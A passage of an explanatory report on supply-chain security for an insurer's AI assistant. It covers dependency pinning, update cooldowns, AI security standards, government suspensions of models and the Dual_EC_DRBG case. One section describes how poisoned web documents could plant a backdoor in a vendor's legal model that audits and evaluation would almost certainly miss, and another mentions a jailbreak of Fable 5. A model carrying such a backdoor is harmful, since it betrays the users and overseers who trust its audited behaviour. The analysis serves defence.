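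The paper's title is a little too strong, because three-quarters of the GitHub projects were below the crossover, where pinning still helped somewhat. The measure also counts every floating link equally. Two copies of C give an attacker more version ranges to target, but the attacker would still have to break into the same publisher's account, so the danger may increase less than the number of links does.

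For applications, He and colleagues recommend a lock file instead. In their sample, 44% of GitHub projects had saved one with their code. But a lock file affects only the project that holds it. When a user installs a published package, npm ignores that package's lock file and chooses the versions of its dependencies afresh.

### A hundred careful maintainers

The same study also examined whether a few maintainers could protect everyone else. It used a map of npm with about 1.57 million packages and 7.87 million dependency links, and assumed that an attacker compromised one of the 1,000 packages with the widest reach. If all dependencies floated, the average attack affected 1.93% of all npm downloads.

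The researchers then assumed that the maintainers of selected packages pinned their direct dependencies, reviewed every update and accepted only the honest ones. This reduced damage most when the selected packages were popular and lay on many of the paths between other packages. Protecting 20 such packages cut the average damage by 12%, and protecting 100 cut it by 30%.

The gains would have been much larger if these maintainers could have passed all their locked dependencies on to users, which npm did not allow. Doing this for 20 packages would have cut the affected share of downloads by 51%, and for 100 packages by 76%, from 1.93% to about 0.47%.

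These are best-case numbers because the simulated maintainers reviewed updates instantly and never missed an attack. Even so, paying for careful work on 100 packages is more realistic than persuading the owners of 1.57 million to change their habits.

### From npm to Python and models

The harmful effect of pinning probably does not carry over to Python. A Python environment normally holds one version of each package, so pinning cannot fill it with duplicates. If two packages need different versions of a third, the installer must find a version that works for both, or the installation fails. He and colleagues expect pinning direct dependencies in such systems to bring little security benefit, do no security harm, and cause more version conflicts. The insurer would still have 175 floating packages after pinning the 25 it chose.

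Models, which the study did not cover, differ more because a model repository usually contains most of what it needs rather than depending on a long chain of other repositories. One commit identifier can therefore pin nearly everything except custom code or a base model stored elsewhere. Leaving a model pinned for a year is also less risky than doing the same with a package that reads untrusted files, because publishers rarely release new weights to close a security hole. They do correct chat templates and configuration files, however, and a pinned model will not receive those corrections.

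### Stale pins

Java developers have long used pinning, because Maven, their main packaging system, does it by default. In *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven*, Vikram, Agarwal and Padhye (2025) examined projects that used any of Maven's 500 most popular libraries. They called a pin stale if a newer, supposedly compatible version of the library was already out when the project was published. More than 60% of the projects had at least one stale pin, and some pinned versions were over a year old.

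Moving to the newest compatible version would have reduced the number of known vulnerabilities in 10% of cases, increased it in 3% and left it unchanged in the remaining 87% or so. The comparison slightly favours new versions, since researchers have had less time to find their flaws. Vikram and colleagues allowed for this by using data from May 2023, which left about a year and a half for flaws to be found. They did not count malicious releases, the danger pinning is meant to prevent.

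Developers have reason to hesitate over updates, because even "compatible" ones often break things. The researchers built a tool that checks an update against the tests of other projects that use the same library. For more than 3,000 of the projects that could have removed a vulnerability by updating, the newer version passed the tests of at least five other projects. Such results are useful evidence that an update won't break the insurer's assistant, but ordinary tests would not reveal malware.

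A stale pin can do great harm. Vikram and colleagues cite the 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit-reporting company, in which attackers stole data on more than 140 million people through a flaw in a Java library. A corrected version of the library had been available for over two months.

### Waiting a week

The waiting period for new components can also apply to updates, so that the insurer is not among the first to install them. Engineers call this a dependency cooldown, and by spring 2026 most of the main package installers supported it. *What's new in pip 26.0* (2026) describes a new option to ignore packages uploaded after a given date, and version 26.1 let users give a number of days instead. PyPI's example is three days. The same setting covers transitive dependencies, so a developer doesn't have to know their names.

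Suppose a malicious release stays online for three hours, slightly longer than LiteLLM's did according to PyPI. If the insurer builds the assistant once a day at a random time, the build has a 3 ÷ 24, or 12.5%, chance of falling in that period. For a company that runs ten builds a day at random times, the chance that at least one does is 74%. The alternatives compare as follows.

| Policy | Chance of installing the malicious release | Average delay before a security fix arrives |
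|---|---|---|
| Newest versions, one build a day | 12.5% | Half a day |
| Lock file, updated every 30 days | 0.4% | 15 days |
| Daily build with a seven-day wait | None, if someone finds the malware within a week | 7.5 days |
| The same, with an exception for security fixes | None, unless the malware passes as a security fix | Half a day |

Whether the third policy is better than the first depends on how quickly attackers exploit known flaws. At the invented rate used earlier, attackers compromise 0.2 of the insurer's 200 packages in an average year, so daily floating builds would let malware in about 0.2 × 12.5% = 2.5% of the time, or once in 40 years. Now suppose the packages get 20 security fixes a year. A seven-day wait leaves the assistant with known flaws for an extra 140 days in total, counting each flaw separately. If every break-in does equal harm, the wait is worthwhile as long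 as the chance of someone exploiting a given flaw at the insurer on a given day is below

0.025 ÷ 140 ≈ 0.00018, or about 1 in 5,600.

For most flaws it probably is, because the assistant never uses the affected feature or outsiders cannot reach it. But the chance could be far higher for a flaw in something connected to the internet if working attack code is already circulating. A uniform wait is therefore a poor policy, and the policy in the fourth row of the table is much better. Dependabot and Renovate, two programs that propose updates to developers, skip the waiting period for security fixes by default.

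Users may have less time than before to install a fix safely. LiteLLM's maintainers say that AI agents can use a published fix to work out how to attack people who have not yet installed it. They plan to distribute fixes for the most severe flaws privately at first and publish them later. This would protect the organisations in the private scheme, but everyone else would wait longer for the fix.

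Waiting also works only if somebody finds the malware before the waiting period ends. PyPI works with researchers who scan new releases, so discovery does not depend entirely on victims, but PyPI also received 13 reports about LiteLLM from worried users. If nobody installed a release in its first week, some of those warnings would come later. An attacker could also write malware that stays inactive for eight days. He and colleagues cite an older study in which malicious packages survived for 209 days on average, longer than any practical waiting period. Waiting works best against attacks on popular packages, which many people are watching.

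The insurer could sensibly use a lock file with digests, a weekly update that excludes any version less than seven days old, and a separate alert for security fixes. Somebody has to spend time on the weekly update, but without it the pinned versions would gradually become out of date.

### Hosted models

The insurer cannot pin its hosted model by digest because it never receives the file. It can usually choose a name instead. Suppliers often offer a moving alias, which points to whichever version they consider current, and dated snapshots, which they promise not to change. An alias is like a floating dependency, while a snapshot is closer to a tag that its owner has promised not to move. The customer has no way to check whether the supplier has kept that promise.

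Even if the supplier keeps that promise, a snapshot's behaviour may change over time. The weights are only one part of the service. The supplier may change the filters that screen questions and answers, the hidden instructions that come before each conversation, or the software that runs the model. It may store the weights in fewer bits to save money. Small rounding differences between processors can also change which word the model picks, and every later word depends on that choice. Two intermediaries may also offer the insurer the same open-weight model under the same name but with different settings.

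The insurer can watch for changes by asking the model questions about its own contracts every week and comparing the scores. This detects large changes better than small ones. With 300 fresh questions each time, the insurer could distinguish a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90% from chance variation in about two comparisons out of three. The engineers would need about 8,000 questions each time to detect a fall from 95% to 94% in four comparisons out of five. Both tests could easily miss a change that affected only one rare type of clause.

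Suppliers also retire old snapshots to free computers for newer models, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5 in October 2026. A customer with a pinned snapshot must then switch models by the supplier's deadline, and prompts that worked well with the old model may work badly with the new one. A customer who uses an alias avoids the deadline but can't choose when the model changes.

A supplier can also cut off a particular customer. On 28 August 2026, after SpaceX bought Cursor, a maker of coding tools, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the final date. Pinning a model version could not have protected Cursor, because the dispute was about Cursor's ownership.

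Governments can also order a withdrawal, but the insurer can prepare for a commercial one fairly simply. It can keep its test questions ready to compare replacements quickly, and write the assistant so that changing suppliers means changing a few settings. It can also check how well the downloaded Qwen model handles the questions that now go to the hosted one. The answers would probably be worse, but the insurer has the weights on its own disks at a fixed commit, so no supplier can change the version it uses.

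## Standards and approved lists as a way of vetting

A pin keeps the insurer on one exact version of each component, but somebody still has to decide whether that version is good enough to use. Two engineers can't properly examine 200 packages and three models, so they would rather rely on someone else's existing examination. Written standards are the usual way to do this.

### From a written standard to a vetted component

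A standard can turn an unvetted component into a vetted one if four conditions are met. The requirements have to be specific enough that two people would usually agree on whether a component meets them. The supplier has to produce evidence, such as test results or build records. An assessor has to examine the evidence, and failure has to have consequences for the supplier.

Suppose the insurer requires any package that reads uploaded files to survive a million deliberately damaged files without crashing. The maintainers of the PDF package run the test and publish the log. A security firm repeats part of the test and signs a report, and the insurer refuses any version without one. That version of the package has then been vetted for crashes caused by damaged files, but the report doesn't show whether it sends contracts to a stranger.

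The arrangement fails if any of the four is missing. If the requirement were only that the package "shall be secure", the firm would have nothing to measure. If nobody examined the log, the maintainers could make it up. If the insurer accepted packages without a report, busy maintainers wouldn't bother to get one. Most texts on AI security specify requirements and evidence but leave the assessment to the supplier or the customer.

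### How a careful supplier can ship a backdoored model

Some standards cover how a supplier works, including how it trains staff, controls access and keeps records. Others cover the component itself. Under FIPS 140-3, for example, a US government standard for encryption products, an accredited laboratory tests a particular version of the product. The standards for AI deal mostly with the supplier's process, probably because there is no agreed test for what is in a model's weights.

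Suppose the insurer replaces its pseudonymous developer with a company that sells legal models. An auditor checks the company against *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from the European standards body ETSI. The auditor confirms that the company trains its staff in AI security, keeps an inventory of its models and data, separates its training machines from the rest of its network and publishes a digest of each model. The auditor also confirms that the company records the web address and download date of every public text it trains on.

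But months earlier, an attacker had put poisoned documents on a public website where the company collects legal texts. The company recorded the address and date correctly, and every statement in the audit report is true, but the model it trained on those documents and shipped has a backdoor.

ETSI warns that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, and wants the records kept so that they can later check whether a reported attack was in their data. The records would help the company withdraw the model, but only after somebody had found the poisoned data.

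An examination of the model itself might do no better. Suppose an assessor asks 10,000 questions about contracts, and the trigger occurs naturally in one question in a million. The chance that the test includes the trigger is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%.

The assessor would therefore pass the backdoored model about 99 times in 100. Examining the component works much better for faults that have a reliable test. For example, an assessor can confirm within minutes that a repository contains no pickle files, or that a package has no publicly recorded vulnerabilities.

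Standards for a supplier's process are still useful, because many attacks begin with poor practices. Trivy's maintainers failed to revoke all their old credentials at once, and a good auditor might have found that they had no procedure for doing so. But an audit covers the supplier only at the time of the visit. LiteLLM rebuilt its release system after the first attack, and seven months later intruders used the new system to build and sign a malicious version.

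### What the main texts require

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) extended its general guidance on secure software to AI in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). The European Union has two relevant laws, the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products that contain software or connect to a network.

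The US defence department, now called the Department of War, issued *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that binds the whole department. Its National Security Agency (NSA) also joined agencies from six other countries in endorsing an advisory guide, which NCSC New Zealand published as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*. The NSA's own edition is dated 13 March 2026 in its *Cybersecurity Advisories & Guidance*.

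| Text | Status at the end of 2026 | Main requirement for third-party components | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-218A | Voluntary guidance | Verify, scan and test acquired models before use (PW.4.4) | The organisation using it |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | European standard, adopted December 2025; voluntary | Assess the risk of external components; justify using poorly documented ones (5.1.2-4, 5.2.3-2) | The organisation, or an assessor it hires |
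| EU AI Act | Law; duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, for high-risk systems from December 2027 | Written agreements between makers of high-risk systems and their suppliers (Article 25) | Usually the maker first, then public authorities |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Law; reporting duties since September 2026, most others from December 2027 | Due diligence on third-party components, including open-source ones (Article 13) | Usually the manufacturer first, then public authorities |
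| Department of War Instruction 8430.01 | Binding within the department since 8 September 2026 | Machine-readable evidence for all software; a risk review of third-party components (3.5) | The department's authorising officials |
| NCSC New Zealand and partners | Advice, March 2026 | Bills of materials, checks on vendors, safe file formats | The organisation using it |

NIST gives the fullest list of what to check before use. It includes the model, datasets, configuration settings, the small additions that adapt a model, and reward models, which score another model's answers during training. ETSI requires organisations to re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use. Under this rule, the insurer would have to repeat the test on which the legal model scored 95%, rather than rely on the published score.

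Guidance differs on how much file formats matter. NIST suggests only that developers consider safer ways of saving models, under a task it ranks as low priority. New Zealand's NCSC and its partners recommend safe formats wherever possible, since these formats rarely have significant disadvantages. The NCSC and its partners give the better advice, given the risks of pickle files. NIST also says its profile is "not a checklist" and expects readers to leave out items that don't suit them.

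ETSI allows poorly documented components under certain conditions. The insurer could keep using the pseudonymous developer's model if it wrote down its reasons, assessed the risk, took measures to reduce it, and shared the document with the employees who use the assistant. One example ETSI gives of a good reason is that no other supplier exists. The Department of War requires reviewers to distinguish open-source projects run by established foundations from those controlled by individuals or small, unaudited groups. PyTorch would do well in that review and the legal model would do badly, regardless of the quality of their code.

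The department's reviewers must also consider six risks for any third-party component: whether anyone will maintain it, where it came from, what it depends on, how its developer handles security, whether users can verify its integrity, and whether a foreign adversary could influence it. The last risk would probably count against the Qwen model, since its developer, Alibaba, is a Chinese company.

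The rules on bills of materials differ in which dependencies they cover. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to list at least a product's top-level dependencies, which would be the 25 of the insurer's 200 packages that the engineers chose. The Department of War requires transitive dependencies as well, so its list would include the other 175. It also wants a record of the models, versions and significant datasets that developers use to generate or test software.

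ETSI requires developers to publish hashes so that others can verify a component's authenticity, but a hash alone can establish only integrity. NIST recommends hashes or digital signatures, and New Zealand's NCSC notes that neither reveals changes made before publication.

The AI Act imposes its strictest duties on makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that set prices for individuals' life or health insurance. Makers and their suppliers must agree in writing what information and technical help the supplier will provide. The insurer's contract search assistant is probably not high-risk, but it could become so if the company used it to price health policies. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

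The Act also has exceptions for free and open-source components, so the maintainers of an open-source PDF package do not have to sign an agreement with every company that uses it. Developers of general-purpose models must normally give documentation to companies that build on their models, but the Act exempts open-source models unless they pose what it calls systemic risk. The insurer may therefore be entitled to less information about an open-source model it downloads than about one it rents.

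The Cyber Resilience Act covers products placed on the market, so it would not apply to the assistant while the insurer used it only internally. It would apply to a company that sold the insurer a similar product. That company would have to check the open-source packages in its product, even those written by volunteers, and report any vulnerability it found to the maintainers.

Following ETSI's standard does not seem to be enough to show that a company has met its duties under either law. The EU can designate a standard so that companies that follow it are presumed to meet certain legal requirements, but the Estonian standards catalogue's entry for ETSI's standard, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation.

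The Department of War comes closest to having all four parts of a vetting system, since it requires evidence before software can run on its networks. However, part of its instruction relies on a much looser document, the department's tailoring guide for AI cybersecurity. Staff may use AI services to develop the department's own software only if the services meet the guide's requirements. Yet the department describes the guide's content as guidance and best practices, and lets its branches choose how to implement risk-management requirements.

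The consequence for failure may also be waived. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a commentary on the department's January 2026 AI strategy, argues that the strategy treats testing and authorisation requirements as obstacles, which a new Barrier Removal Board can waive. It is unclear how often the board will do so for software covered by the September instruction.

Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?*, a law firm's analysis, describes a US defence law that calls for an AI security framework for contractors, covering poisoned data and tampering in the supply chain. The firm expects the framework to influence the wider market because the Pentagon buys so much. A company that had to meet it for the Pentagon might well offer the same product to other customers, such as an insurer.

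### China's filed models

China has gone furthest towards limiting builders to an approved list. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from the country's cybersecurity standards committee, SAC/TC260, covered companies that offered generative AI to the public in mainland China. A company that built its service on another organisation's foundation model (a general model that others adapt) had to choose one filed with the regulator.

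The filing system has all four parts of a vetting system. A company tests its service against the requirements and submits the results. According to *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* by Bit Wise, the authorities then run their own tests and must approve the service before the company can offer it to the public.

But the requirements mostly cover a model's output. SAC/TC260 listed 31 risks, starting with political content such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system. In each of three checks, a company had to ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers had to be free of the listed risks. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. A model with a backdoor could easily pass, because the later draft standard, as Bit Wise notes, did not require testers to try to trick the model.

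The filing rule did not mention digests or exact versions either. A company could choose a filed model and then download an altered copy from a look-alike account.

In a separate clause, SAC/TC260 required providers to assess the security of their supply of chips, software, tools and computing power, focusing on whether that supply was continuous and stable. The committee added this clause after its October 2023 draft. Its main worry seems to have been that a supplier might cut China off, which is understandable given US export controls on advanced chips. Another clause, which came closer to vetting code, required providers to audit development frameworks regularly and pay attention to vulnerabilities in open-source ones.

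The filing rule is probably not in the current national standard. Bit Wise reports that the May 2024 draft removed it after disagreement over its meaning. Some people had read it as a ban on foreign models such as Llama 3, while some Chinese lawyers thought a company could still use one if it fine-tuned the model enough and showed that the result complied. The final version, SAMR's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. Its drafters could have restored the rule, so the draft is good but not conclusive evidence.

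The evidence about the supply-chain clause is weaker. Bit Wise says the draft largely reproduced the 2024 document and does not list this clause among the removals, so the clause may well have survived, perhaps with different wording.

The approval system rests on separate regulations from 2023, so dropping the filing rule from the standard would not end it. A company that adapts an unfiled model still needs the regulator's approval for its own service, and a filed model is probably the safer starting point. The national standard is only "recommended", although according to Bit Wise it may become binding in practice. SAMR also moved the assessment methods from a chapter of requirements in the 2024 document to an annex of reference material.

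### Fewer components, better examined

The best argument for an approved list is that it avoids repeating the same shallow check. Suppose 1,000 firms use the same package and each spends two hours a year examining it. Together they spend 2,000 hours and mostly find the same obvious faults. They could instead pay one team to examine the package for 200 hours, a tenth of the time, and share the result.

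The Department of War is trying something similar with its "enterprise digital arsenal", a catalogue of approved platforms, services and reusable components. Each entry is supposed to come with machine-readable evidence, including bills of materials, build records and security scans. When another branch wants the same component, its officials must accept the standard evidence instead of repeating the assessment. This saves work, but if the first assessors miss a fault, other branches might not look for it.

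Approval also delays security fixes. If the insurer's packages get 20 security fixes a year, as assumed earlier, and each takes 30 days to approve, the assistant would have known flaws for a total of 600 days, counting each flaw separately. The seven-day waiting period added only 140 days. A faster route for security fixes would shorten the delay, but assessors would then spend the least time on these updates, which are the ones an attacker would most like to imitate.

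Models make vetting harder because a new version can behave differently on any question. ETSI recommends fresh security testing after a major update. A Chinese draft from SAC/TC260 required companies to set up a process for reassessing important updates, but Bit Wise points out that it did not make clear which updates were important.

Another objection is that companies may complete the paperwork without carrying out the checks it describes. Bit Wise reports that Chinese developers are allowed to hire outside assessors but almost all test their own models. It also cites an anonymous technology worker in Beijing who says companies can use forbidden training data and hide it from regulators. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a Georgetown University research centre's translation of the final standard, questions whether officials can enforce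 its stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly.

Enforcement in China may be strict, however. NetEase, a company that sells compliance services, says provincial regulators often expect better results than the written minimum. It advises developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 test questions, although the standard requires 2,000. False paperwork is much less useful when the assessor runs separate tests, as Chinese regulators do.

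Assessment is also harder on small developers, because it costs roughly the same however many users a component has. If an assessment costs $20,000 (an invented figure), that is two cents per user for a package with a million users, but about $1,667 per user for one with a dozen, whose author will probably not apply. Since independent developers make many of the models people use, a strict list could exclude much useful work. The European laws' exemptions spare many of these developers the cost, but they leave companies like the insurer to do the checking or go without.

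As small projects drop off the list, more companies depend on the components that remain. This can reduce each firm's risk while making a failure in a shared component more damaging overall, as the earlier comparison of private and shared components showed. The list's maintainers can limit the damage by approving two or three unrelated components for each job. The insurer might approve two PDF readers by different authors and keep the second ready, though it would have to pay for two assessments.

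For ordinary packages, a shared list seems worth these drawbacks if it pins exact versions and can be updated quickly with security fixes. It is less useful for models, because assessors can check a model's source, file format and normal performance but cannot reliably rule out a backdoor. The insurer would still need to limit what the assistant can do when its answer is wrong.

### Whether compliance reduces incidents

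There seems to be no direct evidence yet that complying with these AI-specific texts reduces incidents. NIST says its practices should help producers reduce vulnerabilities, which is a reasonable expectation but not a measurement. Most of the other texts are too recent to have produced useful data. At the end of 2026, the Department of War's instruction had been in force for less than four months, and most duties under the Cyber Resilience Act had not begun.

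Measuring the effect will be difficult even when the rules are older. Suppose 2% of suppliers have a serious incident in a year, and compliance lowers that to 1%. A study would need about 2,300 compliant suppliers and as many non-compliant ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Careful companies are also more likely to comply, so compliant companies might have fewer incidents even if the standard did nothing. But a company that starts keeping proper logs may discover attacks it would have missed before, which would make compliance look harmful.

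Past attacks give some indication of which requirements would help. A basic check of the supplier, as ETSI requires, would probably have exposed the fake Privacy Filter, but not the malicious Axios update, because it came from the genuine project.

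## When an authority can stop a standard component

The insurer can examine a component, pin it and check its signature, and still lose access to it because a government orders the supplier to stop supplying it. Governments can also withdraw a standard, stop paying for the services behind it, or weaken it while people go on using it.

| Power | Main case | What users notice | What helps them |
|---|---|---|---|
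| Stop access to a component | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Requests fail the same day | A replacement they have already tested |
| Withdraw a standard or its funding | The CVE catalogue, April 2025 | Old records still work but go out of date | Another body able to run it |
| Weaken a standard | Dual_EC_DRBG, from 2006 | Nothing | Outside review, and software that can switch methods |

### The suspension of Fable 5

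On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive security work.

Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, the company now needed a licence to provide either model to any other country or to any foreign national, including those in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but he didn't explain why these two models needed controls.

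Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available. On 26 June the government let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, but customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait longer.

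The dispute began when Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes another as blaming the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem.

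Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government gave the company only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic later reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every other model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

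If these tests are right, the suspension kept almost nobody from the abilities described in Amazon's report. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and its first statement did not mention the exploit code. The government's evidence is even harder to judge. Lutnick's announcement of 30 June referred to an evaluation of "diversion risks", but Fox Business could not establish which changes had led officials to withdraw the controls (*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). In a letter cited by DW, Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively and address them.

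The model that returned on 1 July also behaved differently. Anthropic had added a new classifier, a smaller model that screens requests. According to the company, it blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also stopped more harmless coding requests and passed them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints that the model refused basic biology questions and restricted coding more than before. A program could therefore request Fable 5 by the same name before and after the suspension and get noticeably different answers.

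### Why pins and signatures could not help

If the insurer's hosted model had been Fable 5, the engineers' requests would have failed on the evening of 12 June. Pinning an exact version would not have prevented this, because the supplier still has to provide that version. A signature would not have helped either, because the insurer had no model file to check.

Buying the model through a second cloud company would not have helped the insurer, because the model would have been unavailable there too. Many suppliers of online services promise 99.9% availability, which allows about 8.8 hours of downtime a year. Fable 5 was unavailable for at least 438 hours, about 50 times that limit.

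Pinning to an older model would have protected a company from the suspension, but mostly by luck. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so a company that stayed on Opus 4.8, or waited seven days before adopting new models, would not have started using it. If the order had come in September, waiting a week would have made no difference. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that companies whose software adopts the latest model automatically were especially exposed.

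The firm adds that customers may have their own duties. US export rules can treat access by a foreign national inside the country as an export, even if that person never logs in to the model directly. An American insurer with foreign employees could therefore have had to find every internal tool that sent requests to Fable 5. Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

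### Anthropic as a "supply-chain risk"

An authority can also restrict a component's users instead of its supplier. From late 2025 the Department of War wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and War Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Hegseth also said that no military contractor could do any business with the company, but the government's lawyers later conceded that he had no statutory power to order this.

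The formal designation followed on 3 March under two separate laws, and the courts have disagreed about it.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by two judges to one, 25 September 2026 |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary might sabotage or subvert a system | A supplier might limit what a system can do, whatever its motive |
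| Position in late November 2026 | Permanently blocked | In force, while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, violating the company's constitutional right to free speech, and had given it no proper notice or chance to respond. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority of a federal court in Washington said it had "no quarrel" with those conclusions, but that the other law depended on what Anthropic did and not why.

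The rulings also treat Anthropic's control over its models differently. The department's main memorandum warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic gave the California court evidence that once a model runs on the department's systems, the company cannot access, alter or shut it down, and that a new version goes through separate testing and approval before it replaces the old one. The government produced nothing to contradict this. In this respect, Claude at the Department of War was more like the insurer's downloaded Qwen model than Fable 5, which Anthropic could turn off in an evening.

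Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government dropped this claim in the Washington case as well. The judges found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Both courts have a point about the technology, because the maker cannot later interfere with a fixed copy, but a customer who wants improvements must eventually accept a new version, and the maker decides how to train it.

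Earlier vetting did not protect Anthropic. The department had cleared the company for top-secret work after an 18-month examination, and in June 2025 the government had authorised Claude at the highest security levels for unclassified cloud services. Both usage restrictions applied throughout.

For now, the surviving designation bars Anthropic's products from the department's systems and from contractors' work for the department, but not from the rest of the federal government. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to look for indirect uses as well as direct ones. A contractor might have bought a document tool without knowing that it sends text to Claude. A bill of materials that listed hosted models would make these uses much easier to find.

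Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

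### Withdrawing a standard or its funding

The CVE catalogue numbers software flaws so that people using scanners, software makers and insurers can refer to the same flaw. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the catalogue under a contract with the US government. On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned the catalogue's board that the contract would expire the next day. CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, extended it by 11 months at the last moment.

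A lapse would not have broken the insurer's tools that week. MITRE said that existing records would remain available on GitHub, and some organisations that assign CVE numbers already held blocks of unused ones. VulnCheck, a security company, reserved 1,000 more. But the catalogue grew by about 40,000 entries in 2024, or 110 a day, so 1,000 numbers would have lasted about nine days. Once the unused numbers ran out, different companies might have given the same flaw different names, and the insurer's alerts for security fixes would have become steadily less reliable.

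Several board members responded by announcing a CVE Foundation, meant to end the catalogue's dependence on one government. The EU's cybersecurity agency opened its own vulnerability database the following month. A second catalogue gives some protection if the first is lost, but if both assign their own numbers, somebody has to match them up. The simplest protection would be for several funders to support one catalogue, but governments would have to agree on who runs it.

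In January 2026, the White House budget office cancelled a rule that had required companies selling software to federal agencies to sign a form attesting that they followed NIST's secure development practices. The office called the rule, which dated from 2022, unproven and burdensome. Each agency now decides what evidence to ask for and may still use the form.

NIST's practices did not change, and a company can still follow them as it did in 2025. But a company that doesn't may now lose nothing, since an agency can buy its software without asking about them. It is hard to estimate how much was lost in practice, because companies had been attesting to their own conduct, usually without an outside check, and there was little evidence that the forms prevented incidents. However, a supplier that had paid for better build records partly to satisfy the rule has one less reason to maintain them.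 The Department of War's September instruction calls for more evidence than the old form did, so suppliers that sell to both the department and other agencies have to follow two federal policies.

### A standard with a possible hidden key

Dual_EC_DRBG is a method for generating random numbers. Encryption uses such numbers to make keys, so anyone who can predict them can read the encrypted messages. NIST published Dual_EC_DRBG in 2006 as one of four approved methods, and the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, had helped develop it.

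The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a type of curve whose points can be added together. Adding P to itself s times gives sP. This is easy to compute, but working backwards from sP to s is practically impossible. The generator keeps a secret number s and repeats two steps:

1. It computes sQ and outputs most of the digits of that point's horizontal coordinate.
2. It computes sP and uses that point's horizontal coordinate as the next s.

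Now suppose that whoever chose the points made P equal to dQ and kept the number d. This person sees some output and tries all 65,536 possibilities for the 16 bits that the generator left out. One of them gives the full point sQ. Multiplying by d gives

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP,

which contains the generator's next secret number. From then on, the person can predict everything the generator produces. Nobody without d can do this.

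Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out the possibility in 2007, without claiming that anyone had d. In 2013, newspapers reported on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden about the agency's efforts to weaken encryption standards. NIST then advised against using the method and later removed it from the standard. Nobody has published d, so a deliberate backdoor remains unproven, though many cryptographers believe there was one.

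Following the standard carefully made things worse, because a product had to use the published points to get US government certification for the method. It could then pass every conformity test while containing the flaw, and pins and signatures would have preserved it. Users could have protected themselves only by choosing another method from the same document, as many did because this one was so slow.

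Someone who did not create a weakness can also exploit it. Juniper, which makes network equipment, used the method in its firewalls with its own value of Q. In 2015 it disclosed that intruders had altered its software, and researchers found that the intruders had replaced Q. Anyone who knew the d matching the new Q could have decrypted customers' traffic.

There is no known case of this kind in an AI standard. But the white-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues also depend on numbers that only look random, so a standard that specified the random numbers for starting training would need a public explanation of where they came from.

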